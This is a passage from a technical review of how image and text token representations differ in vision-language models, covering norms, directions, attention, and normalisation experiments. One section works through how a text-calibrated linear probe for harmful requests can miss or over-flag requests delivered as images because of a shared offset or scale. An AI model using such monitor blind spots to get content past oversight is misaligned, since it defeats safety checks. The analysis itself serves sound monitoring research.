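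However, averaging makes cones look narrower than they are. Suppose that all tokens have length 1 and that any two of them, from the same picture or from different ones, have cosine similarity $\rho$. If we average $N$ tokens from each of two pictures, the similarity between the averages is

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/N}$$

because averaging shrinks whatever is particular to each token and keeps what they share. For $\rho = 0.1$, the result is 0.53 with 10 tokens and 0.98 with LLaVA-1.5's 576. Tokens that are almost perpendicular to each other can therefore have averages that are almost identical. When Shukor and Cord took the median similarity over individual pairs of tokens, the cones were indeed much less pronounced, and they concluded that not all tokens contribute to the effect.

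The choice of measure also matters for their finding that image and text become more similar in deeper layers. This finding rests on the similarity of the closest pair,

$$\mathrm{MaxSim} = \max_{i,j} \cos(p_i, t_j)$$

which one good match is enough to raise. It increased most in the middle layers and was highest in the deep ones. In the models trained on a single dataset, neither the average over all pairs nor the similarity of the least similar pair showed such an increase. The simplest reading is that some image tokens approach some text tokens while many others don't, which is plausible given that captions leave out most of a picture.

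Krojer and colleagues likewise report that an image token's similarity to its nearest text neighbours typically rises with depth. They found no systematic evidence that a few components with extreme values dominated the cosine similarities. In Shukor and Cord's models, however, image tokens also became more similar to each other in the last layers, so part of the increase in similarity to text could come from a direction that all tokens come to share rather than from matching content.

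In the same study, Shukor and Cord also passed image and text tokens through the model's output layer, as the logit lens does, and compared the resulting probabilities over the vocabulary. These probabilities diverged with depth even though the highest cosine similarity rose. Whether image tokens become more like text therefore depends on which property of the vectors one compares.

The similarity between image and text tokens also depends on where in a layer it is measured. For the vectors that attention produces, before the model adds them to the residual stream, it was about 0.45 in Vicuna and 0.58 in the LLaVA variant. Layers therefore add fairly similar updates to image and text positions, but each update is small compared with what is already in the residual stream. Shukor and Cord think this is how a frozen language model can process such different inputs.

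### Models trained on both from the start

All these models began as language models trained only on text. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared such adapted models with Chameleon and Emu3, two models trained from scratch on images and text together. They found that image and text representations were farther apart in the jointly trained models.

One study computed the median cosine similarity between image and text token vectors at every layer, using 10,000 captioned pictures. This measure compares individual vectors, so averaging can't inflate it. In both sizes of Chameleon, the similarity stayed below 0.10 in every layer. In Emu3 and LLaVA-OneVision, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, it began at about 0.2, then fell to 0 in Emu3 and rose to 0.5 in LLaVA-OneVision. Three other adapted models (Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U) behaved like LLaVA-OneVision.

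Serra and colleagues also grouped the vectors with a clustering algorithm that takes their lengths into account, then tested how far each cluster contained only one kind of token. The homogeneity score for this is

$$1 - \frac{H(\text{modality} \mid \text{cluster})}{H(\text{modality})}$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about whether a vector comes from a picture or from text. A score of 1 means that knowing the cluster removes all uncertainty, and 0 means that it removes none. Chameleon and Emu3 scored 1 in every layer. LLaVA-OneVision fell from almost 1 to about 0.6 in the later layers.

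A score of 0.6 still leaves a lot of separation, although Serra and colleagues describe it as mixing. If image and text vectors were equally common and every cluster had the same degree of mixing, each cluster would be 92% one kind and 8% the other. The same score could also mean that 60% of the vectors are in pure clusters and the rest are in evenly mixed ones.

It's unclear which feature of Chameleon and Emu3 keeps image and text apart. Both were trained jointly on images and text from scratch, both generate images, and both use image encoders that turn patches into discrete codes without any alignment to text. Generating images is not enough on its own, because Janus and VILA-U also do this and their late clusters contain both kinds of token. VILA-U also turns its image features into discrete codes, so these are not enough on their own either. The remaining differences are that all four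 adapted models started from a language model and that Chameleon and Emu3 lack a text-aligned encoder. Separating these two explanations would require a model trained from scratch with a text-aligned encoder, or an adapted model without one. Shukor and Cord's Vicuna models are adapted and lack a text-aligned encoder, yet their closest image-text pairs became more similar with depth. This slightly favours the first explanation, though the two studies measured similarity differently.

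### Tokens that are the same in every picture

Most of these measurements treat image tokens as one population. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found that many image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 hardly depend on the picture. They analysed the tokens from 10,000 MSCOCO pictures at the input to the language model, and grouped tokens whose cosine similarity to a chosen token was at least 0.9. They divided the tokens into three groups they call sink, dead and alive.

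Dead tokens form the largest cluster, about 30% of each picture's tokens. Its centre barely changes between pictures, with an average similarity above 0.98. The centre points in a very different direction from the text embeddings, and its nearest vocabulary entries are punctuation and word fragments. Dead tokens together receive less than 8% of text-to-image attention at every layer.

Sink tokens also look nearly the same in every picture, but they have an unusual role in one of the networks. Fan and colleagues identify one type by its length in CLIP, where its norm exceeds 75 in the last layer. The other type attracts a disproportionate share of attention in the language model despite having little content, and two particular components give it away. A token counts as this type of sink if

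$$\max_{d \in \{1415,\, 2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}} \geq 20$$

In the 7-billion-parameter model, with $D = 4096$, this means a single component accounts for at least a tenth of the vector's squared length. The same components have extreme values in the marker that opens every text. After the second layer, these image tokens point in almost the same direction as that marker, so a cosine measure could count them as close to text even though they contain almost no information about the picture.

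Alive tokens are the remaining 60% or so, about 350 of the 576. Fan and colleagues conclude that only these carry information specific to the picture. Part of their evidence is that alive tokens lie near text embeddings in a two-dimensional map, which is weak evidence because such maps distort distances. Better evidence is that removing the dead tokens did not lower LLaVA-1.5's average benchmark score, while removing the same number of other tokens did. This still doesn't show that each alive token is informative, since the group is defined as whatever is left after excluding the other two.

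Near-identity also doesn't prove that a token is empty. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.98 still differ by 20% of their length, and at 0.9, the threshold for joining a cluster, they differ by 45%. That difference could hold information about the picture. The removal experiments suggest only that LLaVA-1.5 doesn't need this information for the benchmarks tested, not that the tokens have no meaning.

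LLaVA seems to inherit its dead tokens from CLIP. They become a distinct group around layer 21 of CLIP's 24 layers, before the projector or the language model processes them. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, which has the same encoder but a different language model, shows nearly the same clusters.

These groups make averages over LLaVA-1.5's image tokens hard to interpret. In an extreme case, suppose 173 of 576 tokens of equal length point in one direction, and the other 403 point in directions perpendicular to it and to each other. The average token then has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the repeated direction and less than 0.01 with each of the 403. Real alive tokens are more similar to each other than this, but the dead tokens could still dominate both the mean offset and the apparent cone. A method that subtracts the mean offset might then correct mainly for tokens that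 the model barely uses. A few very long tokens can also raise the average length.

Fan and colleagues did not find the repeated clusters in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL, and the image tokens in these models were more diverse. Their abstract nevertheless presents the three groups as a property of image tokens in general. The 60% figure applies to LLaVA-1.5, and averages may describe the newer models better.

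### Separate tokens with meaningful content

A low similarity between image and text tokens does not show that the image tokens lack meaning. Serra and colleagues tested for meaning without using text vectors at all. They took 100 pictures of each of 100 kinds of animal and checked how many of a picture's 30 nearest neighbours in the residual stream showed the same animal:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{30\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \mathcal{N}(i) \cap \mathcal{C}(i) \right|$$

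Here $n$ is the number of pictures, $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of 30 nearest neighbours of picture $i$, and $\mathcal{C}(i)$ is the set of other pictures of the same animal. Random neighbours would give a score of about 0.01. LLaVA-OneVision's image tokens scored above 0.4 in every layer, including the early ones, where each cluster contained almost exclusively image tokens or almost exclusively text tokens. The image tokens therefore carried information about the animal before image and text vectors began to mix.

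In Chameleon and Emu3, the same information moves from the ordinary image tokens to the marker that follows the picture. The image tokens carry it in the early layers but gradually lose it after about layer 10. By then, the marker has an overlap above 0.4 in Chameleon-7B and above 0.25 in Emu3. Much of the text tokens' attention to the picture also goes to this marker, 40% to 50% in layers 2 to 6 of Chameleon-7B. When Serra and colleagues blocked that attention, performance dropped sharply. In LLaVA-OneVision, the corresponding marker gets at most about 20%, and the information stays spread over many image tokens.

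If a method finds no animal at the late image positions of Chameleon, there may be little information about the animal left there. It would then be wrong to blame the modality gap, even though image and text are almost perpendicular in that model. Attention alone doesn't show where the information is. Chameleon-7B's last image token receives between 66% and 86% of the attention in the middle and final layers, but its overlap with the animal classes is close to zero.

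Shukor and Cord compared the weights that image and text inputs use. For each set of inputs, they scored every weight in the language model by its own size and the size of the activations it receives, then kept the highest-scoring 50% or 70%. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of weights in both divided by the number in either. For LLaVA variants, the overlap was about 0.6 between image and text, compared with 0.95 between image datasets and 0.87 between text datasets. Two random selections would give 0.33 if each kept 50% of the weights and 0.54 if each kept 70%. The method also adds some overlap, because a weight's own size is the same for every input. The result suggests that a frozen model doesn't need separate weights for images, but it is little evidence of whether the shared weights do the same thing with both types of input.

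Shukor and Cord found that higher image-text similarity went with better benchmark scores and fewer hallucinated objects, both across LLaVA-1.5 variants and across successive checkpoints of one variant. They attribute these hallucinations mainly to poor alignment between image and text. But a model improves in many ways during training, so comparing checkpoints can't isolate alignment as the cause. Chameleon and Emu3 also don't fit this explanation well, since Serra and colleagues describe them as strong at understanding images even though their image and text representations stay apart.

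These measurements compare image tokens with text tokens. A text-calibrated tool compares image tokens with the tool's own reference vectors, so none of these measurements tests such a tool directly.

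## What differences in direction and length should do, in theory

LLaVA-1.5's image tokens are about 37 times as long as its text embeddings, and in most models image tokens point in different directions from text embeddings. These differences could make the language model handle images badly, or make tools calibrated on text fail on image tokens. Whether they do depends on which calculations use a vector's length, which use its direction, and where normalisation removes the difference in length.

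### How far a layer turns a vector

A pre-norm layer adds an update to the residual-stream vector $h$. Let $C$ be the length of the update and $\phi$ its angle to $h$. The update then has a part of length $C\cos\phi$ along $h$, which only changes the length of $h$, and a part of length $C\sin\phi$ at right angles to it. The new vector reaches $\lVert h \rVert + C\cos\phi$ in the old direction and $C\sin\phi$ across it, so it has turned through an angle $\theta$ with

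$$\tan\theta = \frac{C\sin\phi}{\lVert h \rVert + C\cos\phi}$$

Li and colleagues derived this formula to explain why image tokens change direction slowly. With $C = 1$, $\phi = 90°$ and LLaVA's norms, a text vector of norm 1.08 turns by about 43°, and an image token of norm 39.96 turns by about 1.4°.

The geometry is exact, but applying it to image and text tokens requires assumptions. Li and colleagues assume that a layer's updates have the same length for both kinds of token and make the same angle with $h$. They assume this because a pre-norm layer computes its update from a normalised vector. Normalisation gives the inputs the same length, but the update also depends on the input's direction and on what attention brings in from other positions, so $C$ can still differ.

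*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) measured update lengths in PaliGemma-3B, a small vision-language model with 18 layers. Image and text updates were similar in length in the early layers. At layer 7 the text updates jumped in length while the image updates stayed flat, and in the last layer the text updates were again much longer. In those two layers, text vectors would change direction faster than image vectors even if they all had the same norm. These are averages, though, so one text token with an extreme update could produce such a jump.

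Shanbhag and colleagues instead attribute the slow change to the vision encoder, which has already processed the content of image tokens, while text embeddings still have to gather their context. Both explanations predict that image tokens change slowly. Li and colleagues found a smaller difference in speed in models with a smaller difference in norm, which supports the explanation based on length. Ovis 2.5 is an exception, since its image and text vectors turn at similar rates despite a 46-fold difference in norm. If updates are at right angles to the vectors, this would require image updates at the first layer to be 46 times as long as text updates. Li and colleagues suggest that a visual vocabulary may avoid the slowness, but their formula doesn't include how a vector was made, so $C$ or $\phi$ must differ between image and text in Ovis 2.5.

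The difference in speed also shrinks with depth because the updates lengthen the text vectors. After 30 updates of length 1, each at right angles to the current vector, the text vector has a norm of 5.6 and turns by 10° at the next layer, while the image token still turns by 1.4°. The choice of $C = 1$ is also arbitrary, and with $C = 40$ the image token would turn by 45° in a single layer. The angle depends on the length of the update relative to the vector, so a large norm slows an image token only if its updates are not correspondingly large.

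### Turning slowly is not the same as growing apart

Li and colleagues also argue that unequal speeds drive image and text apart and so weaken attention between them. They assume that the sideways part of each update points in a random direction. If $\Theta$ is the angle between an image vector and a text vector, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\Theta^{(l+1)}\right] = \cos\theta_{\text{img}}\,\cos\theta_{\text{txt}}\,\cos\Theta^{(l)}$$

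They prove that if $\tan\theta_{\text{img}}\tan\theta_{\text{txt}}$ is held fixed, the product $\cos\theta_{\text{img}}\cos\theta_{\text{txt}}$ is largest when the two angles are equal. They conclude that a difference in norm makes similarity decay faster, but this conclusion depends on the same condition.

With LLaVA's norms, the text vectors turn by 43° and the image vectors by 1.4°, so the product of the cosines is 0.73. Under the fixed condition, the balanced alternative is a turn of 8.7° for both, which gives a product of 0.98. This requires both to have a norm of 6.6, which means making the text vectors six times as long. Li and colleagues instead shorten the image tokens. If both vectors have a norm of 1.08, both turn by 43° and the product drops to 0.54, so similarity would decay faster after this remedy than before it. This comparison is not in their paper, but it uses only their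 formulas.

The assumption of random directions is also doubtful, because training shapes the updates. If the directions were random, similarity could only decay on average, but Serra and colleagues found that the median similarity between image and text tokens in LLaVA-OneVision rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. The formula for $\theta$ is therefore a plausible explanation for slow turning, but not a good reason to expect growing separation.

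The slow turning of image vectors could still affect tools calibrated on text. Suppose ten layers each add an update of length 1, all at right angles to one another and to the starting vector. The text vector ends up 71° from its embedding, while the image vector is only 4.5° from the projector's output. A tool calibrated on text at layer 10 would then compare an image vector that has hardly turned with reference vectors that have turned much further.

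### Whether long image tokens inflate attention scores

Qi and colleagues propose a different effect of length, which they use to explain why vision-language models confuse left and right. In attention, each position $i$ computes a query $q_i$, and each position $j$ it can look at has a key $k_j$. The score and the resulting attention weight are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{a_{ik}}}$$

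where $d$ is the number of components in a query or key. Many models mark positions by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on where they stand in the sequence, a method called rotary position encoding (RoPE).

One argument depends on the assumption that an image token $M$ times as long as a text embedding has a key about $M$ times as long, where $M$ is between 10 and 100. Image tokens would then get very large scores and dominate attention. To keep producing coherent text, the model would learn to scale these scores down, leaving image tokens with small weights. Those weights would change little with position, so the model would lose information about where things are in the picture.

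In a pre-norm model, the first step does not follow. As Li and colleagues object, the layer normalises $h_j$ before it computes the key:

$$k_j = W_K\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_j), \qquad \mathrm{Norm}(s\,h_j) \approx \mathrm{Norm}(h_j) \;\text{ for } s > 0$$

The approximation is close at LLaVA's norms. With 4,096 components and a common RMSNorm setting of $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, normalization leaves the text vector of norm 1.08 less than 2% shorter than the image token of norm 39.96, before each component is multiplied by its learned scale.

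Keys can still differ in length, because $W_K$ stretches some directions more than others. *OScaR* (Su, Yang et al., 2026), a study of how to compress stored keys and values, found that key norms differed substantially between modalities in some multimodal models. Such a difference would have to come from the direction of the vectors that $W_K$ multiplies.

Their compression test on LLaVA-1.5 also indirectly checks Qi and colleagues' assumption. They rounded keys to 2 bits in blocks of 32 tokens. The squared error from this rounding grows roughly with the square of the range of values in a block, so if image keys were ten times as long as text keys and equally varied for their length, their error would be about a hundred times as large. The measured error for image keys was about 40% of the error for text keys. Range is not the same as length, and a few outlier tokens may have widened the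 range for text, but this result is hard to reconcile with image keys that are ten to a hundred times as long as text keys.

Longer keys wouldn't reliably receive more attention anyway, because lengthening a key makes a positive score larger but a negative score more negative. Qi and colleagues estimate the scores from the inequality $q \cdot k \le \lVert q \rVert \lVert k \rVert$, which gives only an upper limit.

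In *Look on Demand*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured scores in Qwen3-VL-8B and found that text tokens had higher average scores than image tokens in every layer, by a factor of about 2.5 on average. Qi and colleagues expect a trained model to have already scaled the image scores down, so this result doesn't refute their account. Testing it would require scores from the start of training, before the model could adapt.

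The last step concerns position. If $\phi$ now stands for the angle that position contributes to a score, then

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_{ij}}{\partial \phi} = \alpha_{ij}\left(\frac{\partial a_{ij}}{\partial \phi} - \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\frac{\partial a_{ik}}{\partial \phi}\right)$$

A small weight changes by a small absolute amount, but its relative change, found by dividing both sides by $\alpha_{ij}$, is not reduced in the same way. If the picture gets 10% of the attention, the model can still use position to give one patch twice as much of that 10% as another. Low attention weakens all the information the model gets from the picture, including what the objects are, so it doesn't explain a loss specific to position.

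Differences in direction could explain low attention to images more directly than differences in length. In *MaLoRA*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared image and text keys using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure that is zero when two sets of vectors have the same distribution. In an early layer of LLaVA-1.5, it was about 0.95 between image and text keys, but at most 0.02 between two sets of image keys or two sets of text keys. They propose that queries match text keys better because the model learned them mainly from text. The measured difference doesn't show which keys get higher scores, but the proposed explanation would work even if image and text keys had the same length.

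Part of this difference may be a constant offset $m_K$ that all image keys share. The offset adds the same amount, $q_i \cdot m_K / \sqrt{d}$, to the score of every image token for a given query, so it changes how attention is split between image and text but not the relative weights of the patches. For example, an offset that lowers image scores by 2 divides the odds of attending to the image rather than the text by 7.4. With RoPE this is only approximate, because RoPE rotates the offset differently at each position.

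### What scale and offset do to a tool

The effects on tools are easier to separate if a vector at an image position is written as

$$h = s\,(x + m)$$

where $x$ is the content specific to the patch, $m$ is an offset that all image tokens share, and $s > 0$ is a scale. The derivations for the tools below are original and use only the tools' definitions. They treat $m$ as the same for every image token, which is a simplification for LLaVA-1.5, where many tokens are nearly identical and others are not.

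For the logit lens and the embedding lens, the scores become

$$u_j \cdot h = s\,(u_j \cdot x + u_j \cdot m), \qquad \cos(h, e_j) = \frac{\hat e_j \cdot x + \hat e_j \cdot m}{\lVert x + m \rVert}$$

with $\hat e_j = e_j / \lVert e_j \rVert$. The scale doesn't affect the order of the words in either case, so very long image tokens are no reason for these lenses to return the wrong words.

The offset $m$ can make the wrong words rank first. It adds $u_j \cdot m$ or $\hat e_j \cdot m$ to the score of word $j$ regardless of the patch, so it favors the same words in every picture. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value, but the highest similarity to $m$ among 32,000 random word vectors would be about 0.065. Suppose the right word has a similarity of 0.2 to the content $x$. Once $m$ is more than about three times as long as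 $x$, the offset adds more to the score of the word most similar to $m$ than the content adds to the score of the right word, and an irrelevant word can rank first for many patches.

Real word vectors aren't random, and some may have much larger bonuses. In LLaVA-1.5, Fan and colleagues found repeated tokens whose nearest vocabulary entries were punctuation and word fragments. These look like an extreme case, with little content to outweigh the shared direction. An offset doesn't change the ranking if it gives every word the same bonus. The contextual lens works the same way, with the bonus $\hat r \cdot m$ for a reference vector $r$. It can do better than the embedding lens if its references match the content more closely or have more similar bonuses.

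A sparse autoencoder is sensitive to both scale and offset. If $w_i$ is the encoder's weight vector for feature $i$, and $b_i$ is its learned offset, the feature's activation is

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(s\,w_i \cdot x + s\,w_i \cdot m + b_i\right)$$

A negative $b_i$ acts as a threshold that keeps the feature off for weak matches. With $w_i \cdot x = 0.05$, $w_i \cdot m = 0$ and $b_i = -1$, the feature is off at $s = 1$, but at $s = 40$ its activation is 1. Long vectors can therefore switch on features for content that barely matches them. The offset $m$ switches on features with a large positive $w_i \cdot m$ in every picture, and can keep features with a negative $w_i \cdot m$ off permanently. If $m$ points in a direction that text activations never took, training did not reward the dictionary for learning a feature for it, and the reconstruction will be poor even if the features for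 $x$ are right.

### Wrong threshold, right ranking

The score of a linear probe changes in the same way:

$$w \cdot h + b = s\,w \cdot x + s\,w \cdot m + b$$

but the threshold $\tau$ stays where the researcher set it on text. Take a hypothetical probe for harmful requests with $b = 0$ and $\tau = 0.5$. Two harmless requests, A and B, have content scores $w \cdot x$ of 0.1 and 0.3. Two harmful ones, C and D, have 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows what happens when the same four requests arrive as pictures. AUROC, a standard measure of ranking, is the share of harmful-harmless pairs in which the harmful request scores higher.

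| Input | A (harmless) | B (harmless) | C (harmful) | D (harmful) | Flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | C, D | 1 |
| Images, $w \cdot m = -1$ | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.1 | none | 1 |
| Images, $w \cdot m = 1$ | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | all | 1 |
| Images, $s = 10$ | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | all | 1 |
| Images, $s = 10$ for A and D only | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 9 | A, C, D | 0.75 |

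With an offset of −1, the probe misses every harmful picture, although it still ranks the pictures perfectly. Moving the threshold to −0.5 would fix this without changing $w$. With an offset of +1, the same probe flags every picture. Scaling all inputs by the same factor has a similar effect, but scaling them by different factors can damage the ranking, as in the last row. This case is realistic because norms vary widely between image tokens within one model.

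A monitor's accuracy at the threshold set on text can't distinguish these failures. If AUROC on images is high but accuracy is poor, the threshold is probably wrong, and a small set of labelled images could correct it. If AUROC is low, a new threshold won't be enough. The vectors may have uneven scales, which normalising them would reduce, or the content may not vary along $w$ as it does in text.

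### When an offset does no harm

If $w \cdot m = 0$, the offset drops out of the probe's score completely. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, proved that training produces this situation in an idealised version of CLIP's shared space. They consider a linear classifier that multiplies an embedding by a weight matrix $W$, trained on images by minimising squared error plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert W \rVert^2$. Let $x$ now be the embedding of a whole picture and $y$ that of its caption. The proof needs three conditions:

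- every matched pair differs by the same vector, $x - y = g$;
- $g \cdot x$ is the same for all pictures;
- the picture embeddings average to zero once their component along $g$ is removed.

Each picture embedding then splits into $x = \Pi(x) + \kappa g$, where $\Pi(x)$ is perpendicular to $g$ and $\kappa$ is a constant. With class labels $\tilde e$ that also average to zero, the error becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wx - \tilde e \rVert^2 = \kappa^2 \lVert Wg \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert W\Pi(x) - \tilde e \rVert^2$$

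The second term doesn't depend on $Wg$. The first term and the penalty are smallest when $Wg = 0$, so the best classifier satisfies $Wx = W(y + g) = Wy$. It gives a picture and its caption the same scores, however large the gap is. Intuitively, a component that is the same in every training example can't help tell the classes apart, and the penalty removes any weight on it. The labels have to average to zero because the classifier has no constant term. If they didn't, the classifier could use $g$ as one, and its predictions would shift when it was given captions instead of pictures.

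Zhang and colleagues' measurements only partly support the conditions. The gap was perpendicular to the variation among picture embeddings, with an average cosine of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The average gap for an object class in MSCOCO had a cosine of 0.94 with the overall gap. For single pairs, the cosine was only 0.70, so about half of a typical pair's squared distance does not come from the shared offset.

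Their test of transfer from text to images, the direction that matters for tools calibrated on text, had mixed results. They trained a linear classifier on caption embeddings to detect 80 kinds of object. Its macro F1, which balances missed objects against false detections and is averaged over the kinds, was 66.3% on captions and 48.3% on pictures. Subtracting each modality's mean removed the offset between the means, but macro F1 on pictures was still only 47.7%. Micro F1, which pools all the detections, improved from 53.2% to 57.8%. If the classifier's original weights had been exactly perpendicular to the offset, removing it should have changed little. The large drop from captions to pictures that remained must come mostly from something other than the offset.

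Inside a language model, a text-trained probe can be unaffected by the offset for a similar reason, although Zhang and colleagues' proof does not cover this case. For logistic regression with a penalty on $w$ and an unpenalized constant $b$, the best $w$ is a weighted sum of differences between training activations. If text activations never vary along $m$, then $w \cdot m = 0$. In practice, they probably vary a little in almost every direction, so $w \cdot m$ will be only approximately zero.

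Treating $w$ as perpendicular to the shared part of the image vectors may be accurate enough in CLIP, where all vectors have length 1, but too rough in a language model, where image tokens can be much longer. Suppose the shared part $s\,m$ of a LLaVA image token has length 20, half the average norm, and that $w$ has length 1 and is 0.9° from perpendicular to it. The shared part then shifts the score by 0.31. By comparison, a text embedding of norm 1.08 can contribute at most 1.08 to the score, so a barely measurable departure from perpendicular could push many images across the threshold.

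Even if the offset is exactly perpendicular, the probe needs two more things to transfer between text and images. The scale must be similar in both, or the researcher must normalise the vectors before fitting and applying the probe. Both must also express the property along the same direction $w$. The first condition in Zhang and colleagues' proof guarantees this shared direction, because a picture and its caption then differ only by $g$. But LLaVA's 576 image tokens have no matching text vectors, and its training loss does not require a harmful instruction in a screenshot to produce the same direction at image positions as the typed instruction produces at text positions.

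## Experiments that rescale, replace or move image tokens

A large gap between image tokens and text embeddings may not affect a model's answers, so researchers test its effect by changing the image tokens and measuring the change in the model's scores. Some change the tokens in a trained model, while others retrain the model with the changed tokens. The two methods can give opposite results because a trained model's weights have adapted to the original tokens.

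### Shortening image tokens

Fan and colleagues multiplied LLaVA-1.5's image tokens by 0.01 just before they entered the language model. The tokens then changed from layer to layer much as text tokens do, which supports the idea that image tokens normally change slowly because their vectors are so long. But the model became worse at understanding images, though the main text gives no score for this. Fan and colleagues infer that the projector makes image token vectors long so that they can pass through the early layers almost unchanged.

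It is safer to draw the weaker conclusion that this particular model relies on its early layers changing image tokens very little. Rescaling cuts the average image token's norm from 40 to 0.4, little more than a third of a text embedding's norm, so it goes past making the two equal in length. If a layer still adds an update of length 1 at right angles to the token, the token now turns by 68° instead of 1.4°. The later layers learned to use image tokens that had hardly turned, so it's unsurprising that they do worse with the rescaled ones.

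Li and colleagues shortened the tokens before training instead. They added a LayerNorm layer after the projector, which computes

$$y = g \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad g_{\text{init}} = \frac{T}{\sqrt{D}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's $D$ components, and $g$ and $\beta$ are learned. The fraction always has length $\sqrt{D}$, so with $T$ set to the average norm of a text embedding, every image token starts training at that length. The initial gain $g$ is tiny, about 0.02 or less, and it shrinks the training signal that passes back to the projector by the same factor. In some runs, Li and colleagues compensated by dividing this signal by the average gain.

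They applied LLaVA's two training stages to two language models, both with SigLIP as the image encoder. MMBench and MM-Star are general multiple-choice tests, POPE has questions about whether an object is present, and the other two tests mostly require reading text in images.

| Language model | Added layer | MMBench | MM-Star | POPE | SEED-Bench-2-Plus | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 71.39 | 37.72 | 88.14 | 42.86 | 40.70 |
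| Llama-3.2-3B | LayerNorm | 72.16 | 41.19 | 88.88 | 47.26 | 45.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | LayerNorm, compensated | 71.82 | 41.24 | 88.26 | 45.56 | 44.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 76.80 | 50.34 | 87.51 | 56.65 | 47.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LayerNorm | 75.60 | 48.08 | 87.83 | 59.51 | 47.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LayerNorm, compensated | 77.66 | 50.58 | 87.87 | 58.27 | 49.40 |

Li and colleagues ran everything with a single random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be chance. Llama's improvements of four to five points on text in pictures are less likely to be. Without compensation, Qwen did worse on MMBench and MM-Star, which Li and colleagues attribute to the weakened training signal. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's initial gain was almost as small (0.020, compared with 0.013 for Qwen) and Llama did better without compensation, averaging 62.04 over nine tests against 61.27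 with it.

The most surprising gain was on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects that contains no pictures. Llama's score rose from 45.19 to 53.21, or to 51.60 with compensation. The added layer does nothing when there is no picture, so the improvement must come from the language model's own weights. Perhaps training on very long image tokens damages some of the language model's existing knowledge, and shorter tokens do less damage. Llama's MMLU score before any training on pictures would help test this. On HellaSwag, the other text-only test, the score barely changed (65.96 to 66.01).

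These improvements are compatible with the harm Fan and colleagues observed. A finished model depends on the length its image tokens had during training, but a model trained with short tokens can do as well or better. Training also lengthened the short tokens a little. In the Llama model, the average gain rose from 0.020 to 0.040 during the first stage, which makes an image token about twice as long as a text embedding. Li and colleagues also saw image tokens slow down somewhat during this stage, and suggest that perfectly equal speeds may not be best. Longer image tokens may therefore have some advantage, but nothing here suggests that they need to be 37 times as long as text embeddings.

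It's less clear that shortening the image tokens caused the improvement, because LayerNorm also makes them about equally long, whereas LLaVA's normally vary widely in length. With the default gain of 1, LayerNorm would even out the lengths without shortening the tokens, since those in the Llama model would start with a norm of about 55. Li and colleagues trained such a layer through the first stage, but they compared only its learned parameters, not the model's scores. The gain ended at 0.961, which they take as a sign that learning hadn't properly started. But in absolute terms it moved further than the gain in their own method, by 0.039 compared with 0.020.

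Other models have already been designed around the same intuition. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity with a LayerNorm after its projector, meant to keep image tokens from dominating or vanishing in the first attention layer. Its language model is pre-norm, however, so the length of the image tokens alone should cause neither problem. The LayerNorm would also need a small initial gain to match the length of text embeddings, because at the default gain it produces vectors with a norm of about 45.

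### Spatial questions and shuffled patches

Qi and colleagues suspected that the large norms of image tokens obscure information about position. They repeated LLaVA-1.5's training with image features normalised to roughly the norm of text embeddings. They then tested the model on 500 synthetic pictures of two to six simple objects, using 3,000 questions such as which colour is at the bottom or whether the circle is below the square. Accuracy rose from 56.63% to 59.30%.

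Almost all of the gain came from questions that identify objects by colour alone. Accuracy on these rose from 79.6% to 88.0% for absolute positions and from 37.0% to 42.4% for relative ones. For the relative positions of shapes, it fell from 34.4% to 32.8%. There are only 500 questions of each type, so a change of one or two points means little. But a general improvement in handling position should have helped with shapes too, so normalisation may instead have made colours easier to identify.

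On standard tests, the normalised model gained 0.56 points on VQAv2 and 0.58 on GQA, two large sets of questions about photographs, and nothing on POPE. It gained 3.32 points on CV-Bench 2D, which includes questions about spatial relations. Adding features from earlier CLIP layers helped more on the synthetic pictures, where the model scored 64.80% overall and 40.8% on the relative positions of shapes. Qi and colleagues think these features carry local spatial detail that the final layers lose. If so, part of the problem with spatial questions lies in the image encoder rather than in the length of its output vectors.

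The two normalisation studies also disagree about how normalisation affects attention. Li and colleagues show example heatmaps in which attention was scattered or stuck at the bottom of the picture before normalisation and concentrated on the relevant region afterwards. Qi and colleagues computed the entropy of attention over the image tokens, which is higher when attention is more spread out. Normalisation raised it from 0.76 to 0.90 on the synthetic pictures and by similar amounts on two sets of photographs. The studies used different models, but the entropy figures are averages over whole datasets and the heatmaps are selected cases, so it is too early to say that shorter tokens focus attention.

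Qi and colleagues also shuffled the image tokens of the original LLaVA-1.5 before passing them to the language model. If the model relied on the order of the tokens to locate objects, its scores should have dropped sharply.

| Test | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 78.2 | 77.35 |
| POPE | 87.3 | 87.10 |
| GQA | 61.36 | 58.62 |
| CV-Bench 2D | 56.59 | 56.26 |

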